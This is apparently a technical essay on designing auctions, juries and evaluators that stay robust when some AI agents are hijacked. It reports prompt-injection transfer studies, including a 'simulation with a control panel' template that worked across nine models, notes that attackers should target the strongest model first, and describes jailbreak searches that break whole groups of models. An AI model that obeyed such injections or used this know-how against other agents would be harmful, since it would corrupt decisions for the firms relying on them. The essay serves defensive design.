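Suppose ten agents run a mechanism that can tolerate three hijacked ones, and an attack has a 2% chance of hijacking each agent. If the attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.003%. If all ten agents run on the same model and an attack that works on one works on all, the chance is 2%, more than 650 times as high. Moving to 100 agents, with a mechanism that tolerates 48, would make the risk from independent attacks negligible but leave the risk from a shared model at 2%.

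Shared failures matter even when they are rare. If one attack in 1,000 hijacked all ten agents together, that would be more than 30 times as likely as four independent successes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this problem monoculture collapse and warns that the agents' agreement can make a shared failure look like a reliable answer.

Researchers disagree about whether this contradicts the classical theory. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that the theory assumes independent failures, an unsafe assumption for validators that share a model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the theorems assume only a limit on the number of faulty participants. The second paper is right about the mathematics. If ten agents fail together when the limit is three, the theorems are still true, but their guarantees no longer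 apply. Independence matters earlier, when a designer has to justify a limit of three.

Attacks on current models transfer to other models, though unevenly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the public prompt injection contest and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, built on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes in wording. Contestants could adapt a successful attack to other models, so these results may overstate how easily attacks transfer.

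*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in web agents. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker trying to control a mixed group should therefore start with its strongest member.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, both at least about double the rate expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, so the errors that remain as models improve may be more correlated.

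*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that joint errors in a three-agent system that McDonnell and colleagues studied were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict. More than half of the errors occurred when the agents agreed. In a sample of only 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so low confidence isn't a reliable warning sign either.

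Some measures exaggerate how much AI models share weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But forecasters who reason independently will also be wrong together when an event surprises everyone. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a particular weakness.

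### Mixing models

One obvious response is to run the agents on different models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* recommends choosing validators with different models and roles, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), different models reported hazard codes for seven substances and then voted. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single model failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B never failed together, although about three joint failures would be expected if they had failed independently. This is weak evidence that using different models keeps failures apart, because all of Gemini's failures involved one substance and Qwen's involved three. Even if the substances they failed on were unrelated, the chance of no overlap was 4/7. These were also ordinary errors, whereas an attacker would look for weaknesses that the models share.

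*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. The search finds one prompt that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats the process on the rest. Breaking all eight models in a group from five developers took 5.4 prompts on average. The researchers then trained all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1. This technique, called *distillation*, is a common and cheap way to improve a model. The average fell to 4.1, and further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 3.8. In a group of six models, mostly from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 1.7 after both rounds.

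The attacker used jailbreaks and could see inside the models, so the numbers may differ for prompt injections against a closed commercial agent. The search can also miss a more efficient set of attacks, in which case the true numbers are lower. An outsider rarely has to hijack every player. Eliaz's theorem allows for only two faulty players out of eight, so hijacking three would exceed the limit.

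Mixing models can also mean adding weaker ones. Suppose three AI jurors decide by majority, and an attacker has up to 15 attempts at each. On the prompt injection benchmark quoted earlier, such an attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Jury | Chance that the attacker controls a majority |
|---|---|
| Three copies of Opus 5 that always fall together | 2.0% |
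| Opus 5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol, failing independently | 3.9% |
| Three different models, each as robust as Opus 5, failing independently | 0.1% |

The mixed jury is almost twice as easy to capture as three identical copies of the best model, even if attacks never transfer. Transfer makes capture even easier. An attack that has already beaten the strongest juror and has a 60% chance against each of the other two captures the majority 84% of the time. Diversity helps a lot, but only among models of similar strength with different weaknesses.

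Designers cannot easily know in advance whether two models have different weaknesses. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) compares the problem to *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Experiments showed that separate development did not guarantee independent errors. The paper treats the independence of models with different providers or prompts as a hypothesis that a designer still has to test. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* observes that even models with nothing in common can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. If ten bidding agents all read the same forged appraisal, running them on different models may make little difference.

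A cautious designer can count models instead of agents. If a group of ten tolerates three hijacked members, it can survive the loss of any one model only if no model runs more than three agents, which requires at least four models. To survive the loss of any two, it needs at least nine, since no two models together may run more than three agents. Nine models are hard to find if they must also be comparably robust and not trained on one another's answers. The designer of a jury can choose its members, but an auctioneer usually has to accept whichever agents the bidders send and may not know which models they run on.

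## Mechanisms whose worst outcomes stay acceptable

Eliaz requires the result to stay within what the designer intended even if up to k players are hijacked. Many designers would settle for less. For example, a city that auctions a building contract wants the best builder to win. It can accept rerunning the auction, but not giving the contract to a company that will never finish the work. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) develops a theory for designers who can say in advance which unintended results they would tolerate.

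### Intended and acceptable outcomes

The theory starts from a list of possible *states*, each of which fixes every player's preferences. The players know the state, but the designer doesn't. For each state θ, the designer names an intended outcome f(θ) and a set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes that includes f(θ). The designer also chooses k, the number of misbehaving players to guard against. A mechanism *safely implements* the rule f if two conditions hold in every state.

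- Every Nash equilibrium produces f(θ).
- If up to k players depart from an equilibrium in any way at all, the outcome still belongs to A(θ).

Gavan and Penta mainly consider mistakes, irrational players and preferences that the designer has misjudged. But the condition on departures doesn't depend on why players depart or what they do instead, so it also covers hijacked agents. The acceptable set might contain every outcome above a minimum level of welfare, or every outcome within a small distance of the intended one. It can also exclude threats that the designer would never carry out.

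A mechanism keeps players honest by punishing dishonest moves with bad outcomes. A hijacked agent can make those moves on purpose, so even these outcomes must be acceptable. This is difficult to ensure because which outcomes are acceptable depends on the state, and the designer can learn the state only from the players the punishments are meant to keep honest.

### Three firms and a bankruptcy

In Gavan and Penta's main example, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country. Firms 1 and 2 could also operate abroad, but firm 3 is deep in debt and can't. A competition authority chooses whether to keep the status quo, open all the markets to competition, or let firm 3 go bankrupt. If firm 3 goes bankrupt, firms 1 and 2 split its market and pay its debts.

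The firms know whether demand in country 3 is low, medium or high, but the authority doesn't. The working-paper version of *Safe Implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2022) explains how demand affects the firms' rankings. When demand is low, for example, firms 1 and 2 would rather keep their own monopolies than gain access to country 3. When it is high, they would pay firm 3's debts to get its market.

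| Demand | Firms 1 and 2, best to worst | Firm 3, best to worst | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Status quo, bankruptcy, competition | Status quo |
| Medium | Competition, status quo, bankruptcy | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Competition |
| High | Bankruptcy, status quo, competition | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Competition |

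If the authority could use any punishment, it could implement this rule. The main danger is that the firms pretend demand is low when it is high, because all three prefer the status quo to competition when demand is high. The authority can break up this pact by letting firm 1 or firm 2 trigger the bankruptcy of firm 3. Both firms rank that bankruptcy first when demand is high and last when it is low, so either would trigger it if the firms were pretending, but not if demand really were low.

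Now suppose that bankruptcy is politically unacceptable when demand is low or medium, because most of the firms rank it last. An outsider who hijacks firm 1's agent when demand is low can still trigger the bankruptcy, so the authority must remove the trigger. Because the authority can't tell high demand from low, it must remove the trigger for high demand too, even though bankruptcy would have been acceptable then. Nothing then breaks up the pact when demand is high, so the authority must accept the status quo in that state too and can have competition only when demand is medium.

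### When safety is possible

Gavan and Penta's general condition, *comonotonicity*, builds on one that the economist Eric Maskin introduced in the 1970s. Suppose a rule picks outcome x in an old state, and the players' preferences then change. If no player now prefers anything to x that it didn't prefer before, Maskin's condition requires the rule to still pick x. If the rule picked something else, the players could keep behaving as they did in the old state and still get x, because none of them would have a reason to change.

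Comonotonicity is stricter in two ways. First, x loses ground only if it does so to an alternative that was acceptable in the old state. Second, if x has lost no ground in this sense, everything that was acceptable in the old state must be acceptable in the new one. The second requirement is necessary only when the acceptable sets are as small as any mechanism can make them. In the example, when demand goes from low to high, the status quo loses ground only to bankruptcy, which doesn't count because it was not acceptable when demand was low. The rule therefore has to keep the status quo.

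With at least three players, comonotonicity is also sufficient for any k below n/2, as long as the players' interests conflict enough. This condition holds, for example, if no n − 1 players ever share the same favourite among the acceptable outcomes. A group of ten can therefore include four hijacked players, compared with three under Eliaz's theorem.

In the proof's mechanism, each player names an outcome, a state and a whole number. If everyone names the same state and its intended outcome, that outcome results. A single dissenter gets the outcome it names, but only if that outcome is acceptable and no better for the dissenter than the intended one in the state the others reported. An honest player may therefore gain by dissenting from a false report but not from a true one. If between two and k players dissent, whoever named the highest number gets its choice of the acceptable outcomes.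 Two hijacked players can thus obtain any acceptable outcome, so the designer should include in A(θ) only outcomes it could tolerate an attacker choosing.

In practice, nobody would run a contest to name the highest number. Novikov lists implementation by finite, direct mechanisms, when players have private information, among the field's main unsolved problems. Gavan and Penta leave private information for later work, so their results, like Eliaz's, don't cover sealed-bid auctions. Novikov also describes a result by Philippe Aghion and colleagues about mechanisms with several stages. These mechanisms can implement almost any rule when all the players know the state, but if the rule fails Maskin's condition, an arbitrarily small departure from that shared knowledge brings back equilibria with bad outcomes.

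### Small corrections and withheld prizes

Safety is much easier to achieve when goods are divisible. Gavan and Penta consider two divisible goods and preferences with the *single-crossing* property, meaning that a higher-type player will always give up more of one good for a little extra of the other. Here, a designer can safely implement any rule whose allocations stay away from the edge of the feasible set, however small the tolerance around the intended allocation. This again requires at least three players and k below n/2.

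For example, suppose a mechanism divides computing time and money, and all the players report that a firm values an hour at $2 when it really values it at $3. The mechanism lets the firm ask for an extra hundredth of an hour in exchange for 2.5 cents. The firm would gain half a cent from this trade, so the false report isn't an equilibrium. If the firm did value an hour at $2, the trade would cost it half a cent, so it wouldn't ask. A hijacked agent might ask anyway, but the trade would move the allocation by only a hundredth of an hour and 2.5 cents. When several players dissent, the mechanism divides the tolerance among them so that their combined effect stays within it.

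Under this method, the firm's only reason to expose the false report is a reward of half a cent, which may no longer be enough if an outsider can shift the preferences of the firm's agent even slightly. A larger tolerance would allow larger rewards for exposing false reports, but it would also let hijacked agents do more harm.

A designer cannot make small corrections to the allocation of an indivisible good, but Gavan and Penta still obtain a positive result for the prize in Eliaz's example, which the designer wants to give to whoever values it most. They assume that it is always acceptable for the designer to keep the prize, and that whoever the rightful winner is, at least one other contestant is also an acceptable winner. Under these assumptions, the designer can tolerate four hijacked contestants out of ten.

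However, this guarantee is weaker than Eliaz's. In Gavan and Penta's mechanism, a single contestant who disagrees with the other nine always changes the result, and the prize goes either to nobody or to another acceptable recipient. An outsider who only wants to stop the award needs to hijack only one agent.

### Why somebody must be able to change the result

A different mechanism would not remove this weakness. If a rule picks different outcomes in different states, and every Nash equilibrium must produce the intended outcome, then at every equilibrium at least one player can change the outcome alone.

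To prove this, let m be the list of messages players send in some equilibrium in state θ, and let x = f(θ) be the outcome. Suppose no single player can change the outcome by sending a different message.

1. In any other state θ′, the messages m would still produce x, because the mechanism responds only to messages.
2. A player who departed from m alone in state θ′ would still get x. Its preferences may have changed, but it would be exchanging x for x, so it would gain nothing.
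3. The messages m are therefore a Nash equilibrium in θ′ as well.
4. Every equilibrium in θ′ must produce f(θ′), so f(θ′) = x.

Since θ′ could be any state, the rule always picks x. A designer who allows only the intended outcome in even one state can therefore implement only a constant rule, which ignores what the players know.

The last step depends on requiring every equilibrium to be good. Without that requirement, a simple majority vote like SchellingCoin's would be enough, since no single voter can overturn a unanimous true vote. But a unanimous false vote is also an equilibrium there. To rule out the false consensus, a designer has to let some player break it, and an outsider may hijack that player and break a true consensus.

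The proof also does not always cover rules that allow more than one intended outcome. In one of Gavan and Penta's examples, two of four players rank a first and the other two rank b first. The designer is happy with either, so the result is still acceptable if one hijacked player manages to switch it from a to b.

In Eliaz's prize mechanism, the winner depends on the state, yet three hijacked contestants out of ten can't change the result. This is consistent with the proof because Eliaz uses a stronger idea of equilibrium. Suppose all ten contestants name Ann, although Bob values the prize most. Nobody can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if three contestants other than Bob had switched to naming him, a fourth, who is neither Ann nor Bob, could give him the prize by switching too, and would prefer to do so. Naming Ann is therefore not optimal for every possible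 set of three faulty players. The false consensus is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium, so Eliaz's theorem doesn't require it to produce the right winner.

His theorem therefore depends heavily on how the players think. If all ten contestants are sure that none of the others is faulty, they have no reason to abandon the false consensus. Gavan and Penta avoid this problem by using ordinary Nash equilibrium, but they check only the outcome after up to k players deviate, not whether the others still want to follow the rules. If one hijacked agent gives several sound players a reason to change their behaviour, more than k players can deviate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

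### Votes that cannot be made safe

The results are worst for general voting, where players may rank the outcomes in any order. Gavan and Penta prove that if a rule makes each outcome the intended one in at least one state, safe implementation is possible only when every outcome is acceptable in every state, which gives no protection. With three or more outcomes, the only such rules that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium make one player a dictator.

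Even a modest demand, such as that nobody ever receive their least favourite outcome, can be impossible to meet. If three diners must choose one of three restaurants together and each likes a different one least, any choice gives one of them their least favourite, whatever the mechanism and however the diners behave.

Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, extend the theory to players who may choose their messages at random. This relaxes the conditions, but two standard voting rules still can't be made safe unless every outcome is acceptable. One selects every outcome that can't be improved for someone without making someone else worse off. The other, the *top cycle*, generalises the idea of an outcome that beats all others in majority votes. They do construct a safe rule for cases where the outcomes lie along a line and each voter prefers outcomes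 closer to a personal favourite. The rule makes some concessions to voters on either side of the median, and its results after deviations stay roughly between the lowest and highest favourites.

### One agent and its menu

All the positive results need at least three players, because the mechanism identifies deviating reports by comparing them with the majority. A firm that sends a single agent to an auction has no majority for this comparison.

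With one agent, any mechanism amounts to a menu of the actions that the agent's messages can bring about. A hijacked agent can send any message that a sound agent would send in some other state, so it can choose any item on the menu. Every item must therefore be acceptable in every state. Rewards and fines don't help if the agent no longer cares about them. The only protection left is to shorten the menu, assuming something outside the agent enforces the limits.

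A small model shows how much to restrict the agent's menu of actions. The right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it but the designer doesn't. An action a causes a loss of (a − θ)². The designer permits actions between ½ − w and ½ + w. With probability q, an outsider has hijacked the agent and makes it choose the worst permitted action.

A sound agent chooses θ if it can and otherwise the nearest permitted action. It errs only when θ lies in one of the two excluded strips, each of width ½ − w, and its average loss is ⅔(½ − w)³. A hijacked agent goes to whichever end of the interval is farther from θ. Its error is w plus the distance from θ to ½, and its average loss is w² + w/2 + 1/12. The designer's expected loss is

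(1 − q) × ⅔(½ − w)³ + q × (w² + w/2 + 1/12).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(1 − q)(½ − w)² = q(¼ + w).

Per unit of extra w, the left side is half the gain from a slightly wider menu with a sound agent, and the right side is half the loss with a hijacked one. The best w is about 0.42 when q is 1% and 0.26 when q is 10%. It falls to 0 when q reaches 50% and stays there for higher q.

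The model fits the second-price auction exactly in one case, when the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The average cost of bidding wrong by e is then e²/20, which is a squared error. If the item's value is also equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and only the agent can work it out, the best limits in dollars are as follows.

| Chance of hijacking | Best w | Permitted bids | Expected loss with limits | Expected loss without limits |
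|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | $820 to $9,180 | $25 | $29 |
| 10% | 0.26 | $2,380 to $7,620 | $182 | $292 |
| 20% | 0.17 | $3,260 to $6,740 | $293 | $583 |
| 50% | 0 | $5,000 only | $417 | $1,458 |

A firm with no agent could bid $5,000 every time, which would cost it $417 on average compared with perfect bidding. An agent can therefore save the firm at most $417. At a 10% risk of hijacking, an agent with the best limits saves $235, but an agent without limits saves only $125. An agent without limits is worse than the fixed bid once the risk exceeds one in seven, while an agent with the best limits remains better than the fixed bid until the risk reaches one half.

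Restricting the range of bids at least slightly is worthwhile whenever the agent might be hijacked. A hijacked agent always bids at the extremes, while a sound agent rarely needs them, and when it does, the nearest permitted bid is almost as good. If the risk of hijacking, q, is small, the designer should cut about 0.87√q of the range from each end. A risk of one in 10,000 therefore justifies removing almost 1% at each end, and a risk 100 times as high justifies a cut only about ten times as large.

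These limits minimise the average loss, but they don't keep every loss small. With bids of up to $7,620 permitted, a hijacked agent could bid that much for a worthless item, at an average loss of about $2,900. If the firm wants an expected loss of no more than $1,800 whatever the item is worth, it must permit only bids between $4,000 and $6,000, however unlikely a hijacking is. No choice of limits can bring the maximum expected loss below $1,250, since even a fixed bid of $5,000 is wrong by $5,000 when the item is worth nothing or $10,000.

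The best limits also depend on what the attacker wants. If every attacker were a seller who ordered the highest permitted bid, a minimum bid would serve no purpose. At a 10% risk, the firm would do best with a cap of about $7,600 and would lose only $96 on average. If the seller could also set the highest rival bid, each overbid would cost the firm much more, so the cap should be lower.

Bergemann and colleagues solve a similar problem for an agent that is biased but not hijacked, which sees θ and always wants θ + b. If b is 0.3 with probability 10% and otherwise zero, the best limit is a cap of 1 − √(0.1 × 0.3²), or about 0.91, compared with 0.76 when the agent is hijacked with the same probability. The designer can give the biased agent more freedom because its preferred action is never more than 0.3 from the right one. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions,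 the designer can't improve on a single cap by offering different limits to agents that report different biases. A more biased agent would report whatever bias got it the looser limit, just as a hijacked agent asked whether it had been hijacked would give whichever answer got it the looser limit.

The firm can do better by setting limits for each item separately. If it already knows that an item is worth between $5,000 and $7,000, the same formula at a 10% risk permits bids between about $5,480 and $6,520, and the expected loss falls from $182 to about $7. The narrower bid range makes the agent only slightly less useful because the agent has less left to find out. But the firm has to take the value range from its own records. If it relies on the agent's reading of the item description, an outsider who can change the description can also change the limits.

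## Guarantees that weaken in proportion to outside influence

Some guarantees weaken slightly with each report, verdict or sale that an outsider controls, so a designer who underestimates the attacker still has some protection. By contrast, Eliaz's mechanism for ten players works with three hijacked agents but guarantees nothing with four.

### Limiting what each report can change

*Differential privacy*, a standard introduced in 2006 to protect people whose details are in a database, limits how much one person's data can change the result of a calculation, so the result reveals little about that person. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar showed that the same limit is useful to a mechanism designer, because a player who can barely affect the outcome has little to gain from lying.

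Suppose a mechanism M chooses its outcome partly at random. It is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for any set of outcomes S and any two lists of reports, x and x′, that differ for only one player. If an outsider changes t reports, the factor applies t times and becomes e^(tε). With ε = 0.1 and three hijacked agents, it is e^0.3, or about 1.35. An outcome that had a 10% chance can then rise to at most 13.5% or fall to at least 7.4%.

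| Hijacked reports | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance of an outcome that had a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.35% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20.1 | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | 100% |

When few reports are hijacked, the bound grows almost in proportion to their number, by about 10% per report. It then grows faster, and at 50 hijacked reports it no longer rules anything out.

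Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, derives the incentive guarantee in one line. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 1, then

payoff from truth ≥ e^(−ε) × payoff from lying ≥ (1 − ε) × payoff from lying ≥ payoff from lying − ε.

A player who lies therefore gains at most ε on average, whatever the other players report, even if an outsider has hijacked all of them. The definition also gives a weak form of immunity, in that three hijacked agents can cut an honest player's expected payoff by at most 26% when ε is 0.1. Roth warns that such percentage bounds fail when payoffs can be negative.

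### The price of a less responsive mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's main tool is the *exponential mechanism*. It gives each possible outcome a score q and chooses that outcome with probability proportional to e^(εq/2Δ), where Δ is the most that one report can change any score.

Suppose a company sells software to 1,000 firms at a single price, and each firm's agent reports what the software is worth to it, up to $1. The company is considering prices of $1, which 500 firms would pay, and $0.50, which 960 would pay. Each price's score is the revenue it would bring in, $500 and $480 respectively, and Δ is 1. With ε = 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher price are e^(0.05 × 20), or about 2.7 to 1.

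An outsider who wants the lower price now hijacks agents that would have reported $1 and makes them report $0.50.

| Hijacked agents | Chance of the $1 price if the company simply maximises revenue | Chance under the exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 62% |
| 21 | 0% | 49% |
| 40 | 0% | 27% |

In exchange for this stability, the company chooses the worse price 27% of the time and loses about $5 on average, even when nobody interferes. Honest reports also have less effect. If three firms really came to value the software at only $0.50, the chance of the $1 price would fall by only three percentage points. Lowering ε to 0.01 would make the two prices almost equally likely, and at ε = 0 the mechanism would be a constant rule.

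The cost matters less in a large market. According to Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, the exponential mechanism has a probability of at least 1 − β of choosing an outcome whose score is within

(2Δ/ε) × ln(R/β)

of the best, where R is the number of possible outcomes. With 1,000 possible prices and ε = 0.1, revenue is within about $230 of the best 99% of the time. That is a heavy loss if the best price earns $500 but a trivial one if it earns $500,000.

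Differential privacy doesn't work for a single-item auction. If a bid of 0 never wins, a bid of 6 can't win either, because raising the bid can multiply the chance of winning by at most 1.11, which leaves a zero chance at zero.

Another objection is that if no report matters much, lying is nearly as good as telling the truth. An agent that loses at most 0.1 by misreporting will misreport for a bribe of slightly more than 0.1. Pai and Roth propose making reports binding, so that a firm must buy whenever its reported value is at least the chosen price. A firm that exaggerates may then have to pay more than the software is worth to it. But an outsider can also make a hijacked agent report $1 and commit its firm to buying software the firm has no use for. Differential privacy doesn't limit this harm to the agent's own principal, because it only limits the harm the agent can do to others through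 the price.

Repeated use also weakens the protection. If the same agents report in 50 rounds with ε = 0.1 each time, one hijacked agent can change the probability of a whole sequence of outcomes by a factor of up to 148.

### When a language model judges and pays

A firm that wants to replace its computer systems might ask several AI advisers for reports proposing plans, have a language model choose one, and later have the model judge each adviser's work and pay a bonus. The reports are supposed to influence the choice, so limiting all their effects would defeat the purpose. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes *settlement factorization*, a rule that lets a report influence the decision but not the *label*, the verdict that determines its author's pay.

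The label might come from hidden tests, a later audit or other advisers' reports. Della Penna also recommends converting each report into a standard record of claims and evidence, so that advisers gain nothing from persuasive wording. Running the same model twice, once to decide and once to evaluate, doesn't separate the two tasks if the evaluating run reads the adviser's report or a summary the adviser wrote.

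Some influence usually remains. To measure it, Della Penna compares the actual label with a reference label that the report cannot influence once the decision is fixed. *Leakage* is the largest *total variation* distance between the two labels' probability distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of verdicts. For a pass-or-fail label, the distance is the difference in the probability of a pass. An evaluator that passes a report 75% of the time when the reference would pass it 70% of the time has a leakage of at least 0.05.

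Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. A leakage of 0.05 can change an adviser's expected pay by at most 0.05L. Suppose a pass earns $1,000 and a fail earns nothing. Under the reference label, an honest adviser expects $700 and the best lie would bring $500, so the truthful margin is $200. Leakage of 0.05 could lower the honest figure to $650 and raise the other to $550. The margin would then be

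$200 − 2 × $1,000 × 0.05 = $100.

An adviser may also care about the decision itself, for example because its owner sells one of the competing systems. If D is the most it could gain in this way by lying, honesty is still its best policy whenever

truthful margin > D + 2L × leakage.

With D = $80 and leakage of 0.05, the right side is $180, so the condition holds. At a leakage of 0.06, the right side reaches $200 and the guarantee no longer holds.

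Della Penna proves that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced. For example, suppose the correct verdict is equally likely to be yes or no, and an adviser earns $1,000 for matching the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator leans towards yes by five percentage points, the adviser earns $550 on average by predicting yes and $450 by predicting no. It therefore has a $100 incentive to say yes, even though its report has no influence on the verdict.

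### An outsider who shifts the verdict

Della Penna's theorem concerns advisers who influence their own labels, but the proof uses only the distance between the actual and reference labels, whatever causes it. The bound should therefore also hold when an outsider shifts the label. This is an inference that Della Penna does not state, but the example of the biased evaluator supports it, since the error there is unrelated to the adviser's report.

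If a prompt injection changes the evaluator's verdict with probability p, it adds at most p to the leakage. If the adviser's own report already causes leakage of 0.04, the guarantee still holds under an attack that works 1% of the time, but may not under one that works 3% of the time. Likewise, an adviser with a margin of $200 can suspect a little tampering and still do best by being honest, whereas the eager seller in Myerson's trading plan had no margin.

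The inference requires a reference label that the outsider can't influence. If the label depends on other advisers' reports and an outsider hijacks those advisers, the actual and reference labels change together, and the measured leakage stays at zero. The condition also doesn't cover a hijacked adviser that no longer acts to earn its bonus. Della Penna acknowledges related gaps, including collusion and a single party that poses as several advisers.

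### What a larger bonus can buy

An outsider who bribes an adviser to lie raises D, and the principal can respond with a larger bonus. Multiplying all payments by c multiplies both the truthful margin and the effect of leakage, so the condition becomes

c × (truthful margin − 2L × leakage) > D.

Suppose a bribe raises D to $500. With leakage of 0.05, each $1,000 of bonus adds a net $100 to the adviser's incentive to be honest, so any bonus above $5,000 is enough. At a leakage of 0.10, the net effect is zero, so no bonus is enough. At 0.12, it is −$40, so a $5,000 bonus could increase the adviser's incentive to lie by $200 even without the bribe. A larger bonus can't make up for a captured evaluator because it also increases the reward for pleasing that evaluator.

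Random audits reduce the leakage itself. If the principal uses the reference label with probability p, leakage falls to (1 − p) times its original level. With D back at $80 and leakage of 0.15, the principal needs to audit more than 60% of cases. If the reference costs $50 more per case than the ordinary evaluator, auditing at that rate adds just over $30 per case on average. The chance of an audit must not depend on the reports, or an adviser could lie only when an audit was unlikely.

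Choosing a better label can be cheaper. In one of Della Penna's examples, the answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, and k advisers receive a noisy signal about each. If pay depends only on the group's final answer and the truth, one adviser rarely changes the outcome, so honesty earns almost nothing extra. Each adviser could instead be paid for agreeing with the majority of the others who received signals about the same fact. With signals that are right 70% of the time and a $1,000 range of payments, the margins for honesty are as follows.

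| Advisers per fact | Margin when pay depends on the group's answer | Margin when pay depends on the other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | At most $103 | $321 |
| 51 | At most $1.44 | About $400 |

Tests can reveal leakage but can't rule out more of it. Differential privacy can provide an upper limit. If changing the paid report can alter the probability of any verdict by a factor of at most e^δ, leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 4.9% when δ is 0.05.

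Adding noise to the final verdict is a poor way to get this certificate. If the principal reversed 40% of all pass-or-fail verdicts at random, leakage of 0.05 would fall to 0.01, but the truthful margin would fall from $200 to $40. Subtracting the effect of leakage would then leave $20, down from $100 and too little to outweigh the adviser's $80 interest in the decision. Keeping the report away from the evaluator reduces leakage without weakening the reward for honesty.

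### Malicious players and frightened ones

A designer may care more about total harm than about one player's incentives. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice*, which compares the social cost of the worst equilibrium when some players are malicious with that of the worst equilibrium when all players are selfish.

In the main example, each owner of a computer on a network can pay 1 for antivirus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all connected unprotected ones. Suppose there are 10,000 computers in a square grid and an infection costs 100. An owner whose computer is in a connected group of 100 unprotected ones has a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 1, so buying protection makes no difference to their expected cost. In one equilibrium, columns of protected and unprotected computers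 alternate. Malicious players pretend to be protected, which secretly connects the unprotected columns on either side of them.

| Malicious players | Total cost to everyone else |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,201 |
| 10 | 21,100 |
| 20 | 52,400 |

Ten malicious players, or 0.1% of all players, more than double the cost. The harm grows roughly with the square of their number because each one enlarges the connected group and raises the risk for everyone already in it. Fines can't reduce the harm, since malicious players don't respond to incentives, so Moscibroda and colleagues recommend keeping them out or limiting their number.

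These figures assume that the other players don't know about the threat. Fear of it can lower the total cost, because selfish owners buy too little protection when some of the benefit goes to their neighbours. Consider a smaller network of ten computers where an infection costs 4 and protection costs 1. Three of the computers, A, B and C, form a line in that order, and the rest are isolated. If only A has protection, B and C each face an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the price of protection, and the three owners' total cost is 2.6. If B's owner fears that A's owner is only pretending to have protection, B's possible expected loss rises to 1.2, so B's owner buys protection too. If A is in fact protected, the total falls to 2.4.

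Moscibroda and colleagues assume that players are extremely cautious and prepare for the worst possible arrangement of malicious players. Under their bounds, fear could improve welfare by a factor of at most about 27, but the bounds don't show that an improvement that large ever occurs. Fear can also do harm. In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, warning language models about malicious agents that did not exist made the models less likely to reach agreement.

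### Learning prices from corrupted sales

An outsider can also manipulate a seller that learns from its customers' behaviour. Suppose every buyer values a product at $0.60, but the seller knows only that the value is between $0 and $1. It can find the value by repeatedly halving the range, raising the price after a sale and lowering it after a refusal. If an outsider hijacks the first shopping agent and makes it refuse a price of $0.50, the seller will conclude that the value is lower and never try a higher price. It ends up charging just under $0.50 and loses about $100,000 over a million customers.

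*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adds checks to this search. Before each halving, the seller tries the prices at both ends of the current range. A refusal at the lower end or a sale at the upper end reveals a mistake, and the seller goes back one step. Once the range is tiny, the seller keeps checking until the range has passed C + 1 times, where C is the largest number of false signals the seller expects. At least one of those passes must be genuine, so the seller can safely charge the lower price from then on.

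The seller's *regret* is the revenue it loses compared with knowing the value from the start. Adding up the bounds in the paper gives a regret of at most about

5 log₂ T + 19C + 3

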